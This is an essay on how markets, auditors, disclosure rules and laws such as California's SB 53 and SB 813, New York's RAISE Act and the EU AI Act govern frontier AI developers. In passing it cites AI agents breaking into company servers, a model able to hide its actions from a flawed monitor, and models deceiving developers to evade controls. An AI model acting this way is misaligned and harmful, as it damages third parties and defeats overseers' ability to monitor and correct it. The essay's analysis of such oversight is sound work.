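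Purchasers do sometimes act on behalf of strangers. Western clothing retailers wrote safety standards for factory workers into their supply contracts, as Clark and Hadfield describe, but it took the notorious collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh in 2013 to make them do so.

Liability is a more general answer. If victims can sue, the developer has to pay for harm to people who never bought its product, and if it has insurance, its insurer has to take that harm into account too. The insurer charges an annual premium, so the developer pays for the risk of a lawsuit every year, even if nobody ever sues.

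Suppose a disaster would lead to $10 billion in claims and, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of one each year is 2% for a careless developer and 0.2% for a careful one. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the careless developer should pay $200 million a year for cover and the careful one $20 million. Being careful would then save a developer $180 million a year, far more than the $20 million cost of the testing step. But if the insurer can't tell them apart and covers equal numbers of each, it has to charge every developer $110 million, and being careful no longer lowers a developer's premium.

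Limits on cover weaken the incentive even when the insurer has perfect information. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the premiums fall to $20 million and $2 million. Being careful then saves $18 million a year, which is less than the testing step costs. The developer would still face claims above the limit, but only up to the value of what it owns. If a disaster causes more damage than the policy and the company's assets can cover, some victims go unpaid, and the company has no financial reason to prevent that part of the harm.

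Liability and insurance are therefore a good answer for medium-sized harms and a poor one for the largest. They also depend on courts that will hold developers responsible. California's suit against OpenAI could help settle the law, because the state wants the company held legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A win for the state would give insurers a firmer basis for setting prices. But insurers that exclude AI-related harm altogether can't reward anyone for being careful.

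### Regulatory markets and the double observation problem

A regulatory market addresses harm to third parties more directly, because the government decides which harms to regulate. In Clark and Hadfield's design, the government sets the outcomes that developers must achieve, such as a maximum rate for a type of accident. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve and check those outcomes, and compete to sell their services to developers. The government licenses the private regulators and supervises the market. Under self-regulation, by contrast, developers choose their own goals.

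Clark and Hadfield want to bring private money and talent into regulation because they think governments are too slow and underfunded to keep up with AI. They point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. A private regulator has more to gain than a government agency from inventing a cheaper or more reliable test, because it could use the test to win customers.

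But developers choose their regulator, and they may prefer a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. They use the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate the limits of mixing public and private regulation.

Under market-based regulation, the private regulator must be able to see what the developer does, and the government must be able to see what the private regulator does. If the government reads only the regulator's report, it can't tell whether a clean report comes from a thorough review that found nothing wrong or from a regulator that hardly looked.

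AI developers already have this kind of influence over the people who check them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR used about $400,000 worth, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). These facts show how much an auditor can depend on the company it examines, even if it is a nonprofit, though they don't show that METR was lenient.

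### Paying private regulators to be thorough

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators. Each regulator in the model chooses to be thorough or lax. A thorough regulator spends more on staff and tools and detects a careless developer with some probability, while a lax one detects nothing. Developers race to release a valuable new system, and those that skip precautions move faster. Each developer sees how thorough its regulator is before deciding whether to take precautions, and can take them always, never, or only under a thorough regulator.

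Bova and colleagues compare two payment schemes. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only for catching careless developers. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let a careless developer through.

The table shows the regulator's profit under their formulas in one of their main cases, where a thorough regulator detects 60% of careless developers and the payment is 1.2 times the extra cost of being thorough. Profits are in units of that extra cost.

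| How developers behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant incentive, thorough regulator | Vigilant incentive, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator always earns more by being lax. Raising the bounty to 5 would make it profitable to catch careless developers at first, but it would not solve the problem, because the bounty pays regulators only for catching carelessness, not for preventing it. Once developers behave well under thorough regulators, those regulators have no bounties to collect, so they stop spending on detection and the developers go back to cutting corners.

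The vigilant incentive makes thoroughness more profitable than laxity when developers respond to it, as the bottom row shows. The payment only needs to slightly exceed the extra cost of being thorough. But if developers are always careful, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one 0.2, so regulators may become complacent, which could let developers become careless again.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 developers that tend to copy their more successful peers. They looked at conditions where developers would cut corners even though society would be better off if they did not. Under bounties, the simulated market mostly settled on lax regulators and careless developers. Under vigilant incentives, thorough regulators became much more common, but some remained lax.

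In the model, regulators who caught too many careless developers also slowed down work whose risks were low enough to be worth taking, so more detection was not always better. With a suitable payment, a detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance. When the size of the risk was uncertain, regulatory markets balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did. That comparison depends on the model's assumptions about both systems, so it is weak evidence about how real agencies would compare.

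The most doubtful assumption is that the government always finds out when a private regulator has missed something. Bova and colleagues recognise that their scheme needs a government with strong monitoring of its own. A small extension of the model shows how much depends on it. Suppose the government discovers only a fraction *q* of the careless developers that a lax regulator lets through. If the payment is *g*, the lax regulator can expect to keep (1 − *q*)*g*, while a thorough one keeps *g* − 1. Thoroughness pays only if:

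*g* − 1 > (1 − *q*)*g*, which simplifies to *g* > 1/*q*.

If the government discovers every lapse, the payment must exceed the extra cost per developer, as in the original model. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must exceed ten times that cost. With an extra cost of $5 million, the government would have to pay the regulator more than $50 million for each developer the regulator oversees. Bova and colleagues also found that very large payments lead to overregulation, because they make it worthwhile for regulators to be thorough even where the risks are low.

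A government could instead take away the licence of any regulator it catches being lax. If the payment is 1.2 and the government discovers one lapse in ten, regulators would stay thorough if the licence were worth more than 8.8 times the extra cost of thoroughness. That is plausible for a regulator with many customers and a long future, but less so for a new one that may go out of business anyway.

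So even with a regulatory market, the government still has to understand AI developers. It could save effort by inspecting a random sample of developers and comparing its findings with the private regulators' reports, but it would still need inspectors with the skill and access to find what a private regulator had missed.

### What California's SB 813 enacted

California has taken a step towards licensed private checking but has not created a regulatory market. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026. Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop a way of designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the methods to assess them.

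The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Nine days after signing it, Newsom issued an order that moved the deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding outright, but they do not remove the pressure that Saurous described, because a developer can still decide not to hire the same auditor next year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote a companion law on registering AI auditors, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry should not "grade its own homework". Under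 SB 813, an IVO can assess a developer in place of the developer assessing itself, though the developer can still choose and pay the IVO.

SB 813 also states that no one has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary. The kind of regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield describe has to be mandatory, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

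The law also does little to give buyers information about particular developers. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its standards and methods, its funding and any changes to its application. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions in the published version as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The report does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer. Buyers will be able to learn which auditors the state considers competent, but they will have to ask for the findings if they want them.

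Developers do have one possible reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. If managers ignored warnings in the audit report, however, an injured person's lawyers could use the report against the company.

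An earlier version of the bill offered developers a much larger reward. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. If the certifiers had been lax, the bill would have weakened liability, which is the main protection that market-based regulation offers to people who aren't customers. The enacted version avoids that danger but gives developers a weaker incentive.

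On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for going further. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the regulatory-markets proposal, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, CalMatters reported. These measures would add the mandatory verification and licensing that SB 813 lacks.

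The experts also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. That would depart from Clark and Hadfield's design, in which private regulators compete for developers' business. An assigned auditor would have less reason to please the company it examines, but it might also have less reason to invent better tests. All of this is still only proposed, and the legislature would have to pass new laws to make verification compulsory.

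## What developers publish by choice

California's proposals would require developers to undergo outside checks, but developers published the first safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily. Some economists have argued that voluntary disclosure should be enough, because buyers will take a company's silence as a sign that it has something to hide.

### Why silence should be impossible

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the idea with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would earn more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, buyers assume that the box is empty. The seller does best to print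 the true number, even if he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Voluntary disclosure can spread until almost every developer discloses, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose that developers' safety quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every developer is silent, buyers expect 50. Developers above 50 therefore gain by disclosing their scores, which leaves the silent ones with an average of 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then disclose, which lowers the silent average to 12.5, and so on until only a developer at 0 has no reason to disclose. The government would not need to require disclosure, provided that it banned lying.

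The result changes a good deal if disclosure has a cost. Let *t* be the quality below which developers stay silent, so that the silent ones average *t*/2. If disclosure costs 10, a developer exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

A fifth of developers now stay silent. Inattentive buyers can do more damage. Suppose disclosure is free, but half the buyers assume that a silent developer is average and pay 50, while the other half work out the true average and pay *t*/2. A silent developer that sells to both groups earns the mean of the two prices:

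*t* = ½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/2, so *t* ≈ 33.

The inattentive buyers then pay 50 for products with an average quality of about 17. If disclosure also costs 10, the threshold rises to about 47, and nearly half the developers don't disclose.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Above all, the argument requires that buyers can check a seller's claims. Grossman limits it to facts that anyone can easily verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify, and so is OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A claim to have run a particular biological test is precise enough, but customers cannot check it because they cannot see the test records. If a developer at 10 can claim to be at 90 without being caught, every developer will claim 90. Buyers will then ignore the claims and pay everyone 50, and careful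 developers will earn nothing extra.

Buyers must also know that the developer has something to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* identifies this as a key assumption that may not hold in practice. From outside, a developer that never ran a test looks the same as one that ran it and disliked the result. Suppose one developer in ten has not measured its safety, and buyers cannot tell which. Even if disclosure is free and every buyer is sceptical, developers with scores below about 24 can stay silent and pass for untested ones. If half the developers have not measured their safety, the threshold is about 41.

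Disclosure by AI developers can help attackers, rivals or plaintiffs. These risks may well be greatest for the most capable models, so a developer may be silent out of caution rather than carelessness.

Grossman proposes a warranty for quality that buyers cannot check. Few people can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see that it has broken down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full coverage. An AI developer could credibly promise to pay for modest failures, such as a leak of a customer's data, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

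### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the safety tests they had run. Google made similar promises after a G7 meeting that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul pledge let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

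In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that a spokesperson had said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", and that Google had still not published one a week later. Google also did not answer when they asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

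Other companies had lapses in the same year. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, weeks before publishing its card. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a card, on the grounds that this was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released its leading model, Grok 4, without a card. According to Nolan (2025), the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details.

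The explanation for GPT-4.1 raises a problem beyond lateness, because it let OpenAI decide which of its models were important enough to report on.

It can even be unclear whether a card is missing. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and a more powerful version, GPT-5.4 Pro, with a card that covered only the first. OpenAI's earlier Pro versions used the same underlying model as the ordinary versions, with more computing power for each question, so the company treated tests of the ordinary version as a good guide to both. That is partly reasonable, but extra computing power can raise a model's scores. With GPT-5, OpenAI tested the Pro version's biological abilities separately because the model was close to the High threshold. Readers of the GPT-5.4 card could not tell whether OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

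A promised card that has not appeared may only be late, and when several leading companies are late at once, a buyer learns little from any one missing card. Buyers who behaved as Grossman assumes would instead have treated each of these models as the worst it could be. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and safety standards were falling across the industry.

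### Accurate but selective disclosure

A developer can publish a card on time and still leave out what readers need. Critics complained that Meta's 2025 safety report for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. In 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula published an analysis of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which usually means test questions a model may have seen in training. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula did not consider poor transparency unique to Anthropic, and described many of its concerns as common to the leading developers.

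Some omissions do little harm because the developer points them out. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI explains that it tested the base model without the safeguards used in the finished product. Readers therefore know that the scores measure the model's own behaviour rather than that of the whole product. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

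A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores alone if it does not disclose how it chose them. Suppose a model is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100 each time it takes a test. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the best score will report 83 on average, although the average run scores 50. Readers can allow for this if they know there were five runs. Developers can also choose which tests to report. If readers had a list of every test the developer ran, they could assume the worst about any missing score, which would give the developer a reason to publish it. Readers without that list do not know that a score is missing.

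Most frameworks leave developers a lot of discretion over what they disclose, and the texts METR compiled in December 2025 show how much their promises vary. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities and "may also consider" telling other organisations. Magic promises its board of directors quarterly reports on its framework.

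### How developers revise their frameworks

Developers can also change their promises after outsiders have begun to rely on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025 the company committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. In August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.

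In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) set out in September to measure how often developers make such changes without identifying them. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). Only seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments.

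In the study, a commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- its threshold or trigger
- who takes part
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result of a finding

Zhu asked what a reader would learn about each material change from the company's account alone. The strict standard requires the account to make clear that the commitment changed and in which direction. The lenient standard also accepts an account that points to the commitment, or to a specific group of commitments that includes it, without explaining the change.

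| Change | The company's account | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| For high-risk models, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" | States the old rule and the new one | Identified | Identified |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Silent | Identified |
| OpenAI weakened a promise to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments | Does not mention it | Silent | Silent |

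Companies had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The two standards differ on about a third of the changes, where the company had pointed towards the change without saying what it was.

Zhu's percentages exclude the other four pairs, all from xAI, which published no account of any revision. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the figures to about 71% and 43%. But the percentages also exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published redlines showing every edit.

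Zhu also found that, of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and the company gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025 it replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions.

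The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta, so it does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. With additions included, weakenings make up about 48% of material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

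Under the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but less likely to describe the weakening clearly. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since people who write changelogs may be more interested in what is new.

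Longer explanations did not reliably leave fewer changes silent. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its largest revision, but 67% of the changes were silent under the strict standard. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of its 2026 revision listed six separate items and left 48% silent. With only eight pairs to compare, this is only weak evidence about what makes a good account.

### How far to trust the figures

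A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of its decisions individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Claude then coded the full set three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any repeat disagreed with the existing codes. New instances of the model coded those 249 again without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

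Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on how well the company had announced it. Agreement on the announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on that sample, compared with 58% for Zhu's.

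The lenient rate is the least certain of the main results. It fell from 53% before the re-examination to 30% at the end, because Zhu decided that many accounts that had seemed to omit the change did point towards it. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, but it falls to 49% if each section of a framework counts once.

One person designed the coding rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled disputes, and no other human coded the texts independently. The AI models that coded the texts all came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu has released the documents, the codes and the reasons for them, so readers can check individual decisions. A second team of human coders would make the percentages much more convincing, but readers don't need one to confirm that OpenAI's changelog omits a particular change.

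### The case for flexible commitments

Developers have good reason to revise their frameworks, because knowledge of the risks is changing quickly. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He therefore wants companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions.

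Developers can legitimately relax a rule when they revise their safety frameworks. Microsoft's framework allows for scientific advances that add requirements or make existing ones unnecessary, and Magic may raise its threshold if evidence emerges that more capable models are safe. Companies would probably make fewer commitments if they could never relax them.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required security was in place. Under version 3.0 of its policy, released that month, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and only while it keeps a significant lead. Anthropic (2026) said the revision drew on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still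 achievable in the current environment".

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. It also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the decision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, advocated the change.

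The argument for learning by experience is strongest for tests and thresholds, where new evidence can show that an old rule was mistaken. It is weaker for the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped largely because of competition. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. GovAI is right that keeping an empty promise would have been worse. But outsiders should then treat a flexible commitment as a statement of a company's current intentions, and rely on it less than on a binding one.

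### What a list of changes would add

Companies could remain free to revise their commitments and still make each revision easy to follow. Zhu proposes that they list every material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and do so in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing legal duties require companies to justify revisions but not to provide such a list. A justification explains why a framework changed, and a reader can accept it without learning which commitments were removed. Karnofsky's approach also needs this list, since outsiders cannot judge whether a framework is improving unless they know what the company changed.

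Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to recording any differences from the previous version in a change log. In its account of version 3.0, Anthropic explained at length the end of its old promise to pause, but under Zhu's strict standard it failed to identify 58 of 86 material changes. One of those 58 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

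A list of changes would also meet the condition on which Grossman's argument depends, because anyone with the old and new versions could easily check it. A company that left out an unwelcome change would risk exposure. This works only if readers can get the old versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to the first version in 2023, and the earlier texts remain available. Anthropic also published a changelog covering four versions of a separate compliance framework, but it withdrew the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Meta once replaced its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones.

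A redline is the easiest way to show every edit because software can produce it automatically, but it does not separate important changes from trivial ones. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 marks 15 edits, six of them editorial. The other nine make five material changes, and Anthropic published nothing stating whether two of these strengthened or weakened the commitment. It could have explained this in a short list alongside the redline.

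## What the law makes developers disclose

Three laws require developers to publish some of what they have been publishing voluntarily. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice gives developers a detailed way to comply.

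### The three regimes compared

The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the part of the European code about severe risks, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The figures for European fines come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

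| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
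| What the public receives | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Same | Summaries of the framework and of each Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What an authority receives | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | The full framework and Model Reports; incident reports |
| Main deadlines | Model report by the day of release; framework changes within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months or on another schedule; incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Model Report by the day of release, with some extensions; framework within five business days of approval; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
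| Permitted redactions | In published documents, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same | In Model Reports sent to the authority, only where national security law requires it; in public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

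Much of the final text of New York's RAISE Act matches California's SB 53 word for word because New York's governor negotiated a rewrite. She signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states' laws cover models based on the computing power used in training, including any later fine-tuning, so a developer can no longer exempt a model by declaring that it is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders usually can't see how much computing power a developer used. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. Developers also keep some discretion over modified models, because their own frameworks describe how they decide whether a new version is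 different enough to need a new report.

The European threshold is ten times lower. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act but can show its compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

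### What developers have to write down

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not specify how strict the framework must be on any of them. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording may give its regulator slightly more room to reject a vague framework.

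When it releases a new model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. For smaller companies, the report covers the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company, so it contains little about safety. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A large developer that released a covered model without a card would now be breaking the law from the day of release, even if it promised to publish one later.

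The European Model Report is much more detailed. The developer must give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it drew out the model's abilities, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. With this material, it can check some things that readers of a system card have to take on trust, such as whether the testers made a serious effort. The public may see only a high-level summary.

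Both states require developers to explain their redactions as far as secrecy allows and to keep the unredacted text for five years, much as SB 813 requires of auditors. The explanations at least let readers know that something is missing. But the law requires summaries of risk assessments, and a developer that leaves an unwelcome result out of a summary has not redacted anything. It might still be liable if the omission made the summary materially misleading.

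### Which incidents developers must report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of four events:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

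A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

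This leaves out many events that outsiders would want to know about. The next table applies the definitions to five invented cases.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's servers and does $10 million of damage | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer as described above | Report within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
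| A model permanently disables a power station's controls, with no injuries and less than $1 billion of damage | No report, with the same exception | Report within 2 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Report within 10 days |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitor, and no harm follows | Report, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No incident report, but the developer may have to update its Model Report |

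The second case resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If such an attack hurt nobody and caused losses far below $1 billion, OpenAI's duty to report it in California would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and hardly at all on the break-in.

A narrow definition keeps a small state office from receiving many trivial reports, but it also leaves out most near misses. Under the European code, developers don't have to report each near miss as it happens, although they may have to revise a Model Report or reassess their framework because of one.

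The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an internal inquiry. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

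In California, an incident report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Under the European code, the first report must describe the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

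Few of these details will reach buyers or insurers. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in both states. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028, but the summaries will contain only anonymised and combined information. Market-based regulation depends on knowing which developers had the incidents, and an insurer could learn from the summaries only that the industry had, for example, six critical incidents in a year, even if one developer had five of them.

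### One finding under each regime

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, staff at a large developer find a flaw in the system that monitors a model they use to write code. The flaw is similar to the one METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. The model could have hidden its actions, but there is no sign that it did. The company plans to release the model on 1 September.

Neither state would require an incident report, since nothing has happened yet. In California, if an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use covers the flaw, the company must send a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. On a three-month schedule, the summary would arrive by about 1 June. The company may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, the state's office, part of the Department of Financial Services, must agree to any change of schedule.

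Both offices must keep the summaries confidential and limit which staff can read them. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment or to test the model, so if the developer calls the flaw minor in its summary, the office would have little basis for disagreeing. New York's office can write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more.

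The AI Office in Brussels would probably find out later. Under the code, a developer must submit a Model Report when it places a model on the market, in this case on 1 September. It can submit the report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop and oversee other models.

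The AI Office could learn of the flaw sooner if the company already sells a similar model. If the flaw seriously undermined the case that the model on sale is safe, the company would have to update that model's existing Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

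The public would learn nothing before September. When the company releases the model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model. The summary might mention the flaw, perhaps in a sentence about a problem the company has since repaired. If the company never released the model, it would not have to publish a report on it, because both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party.

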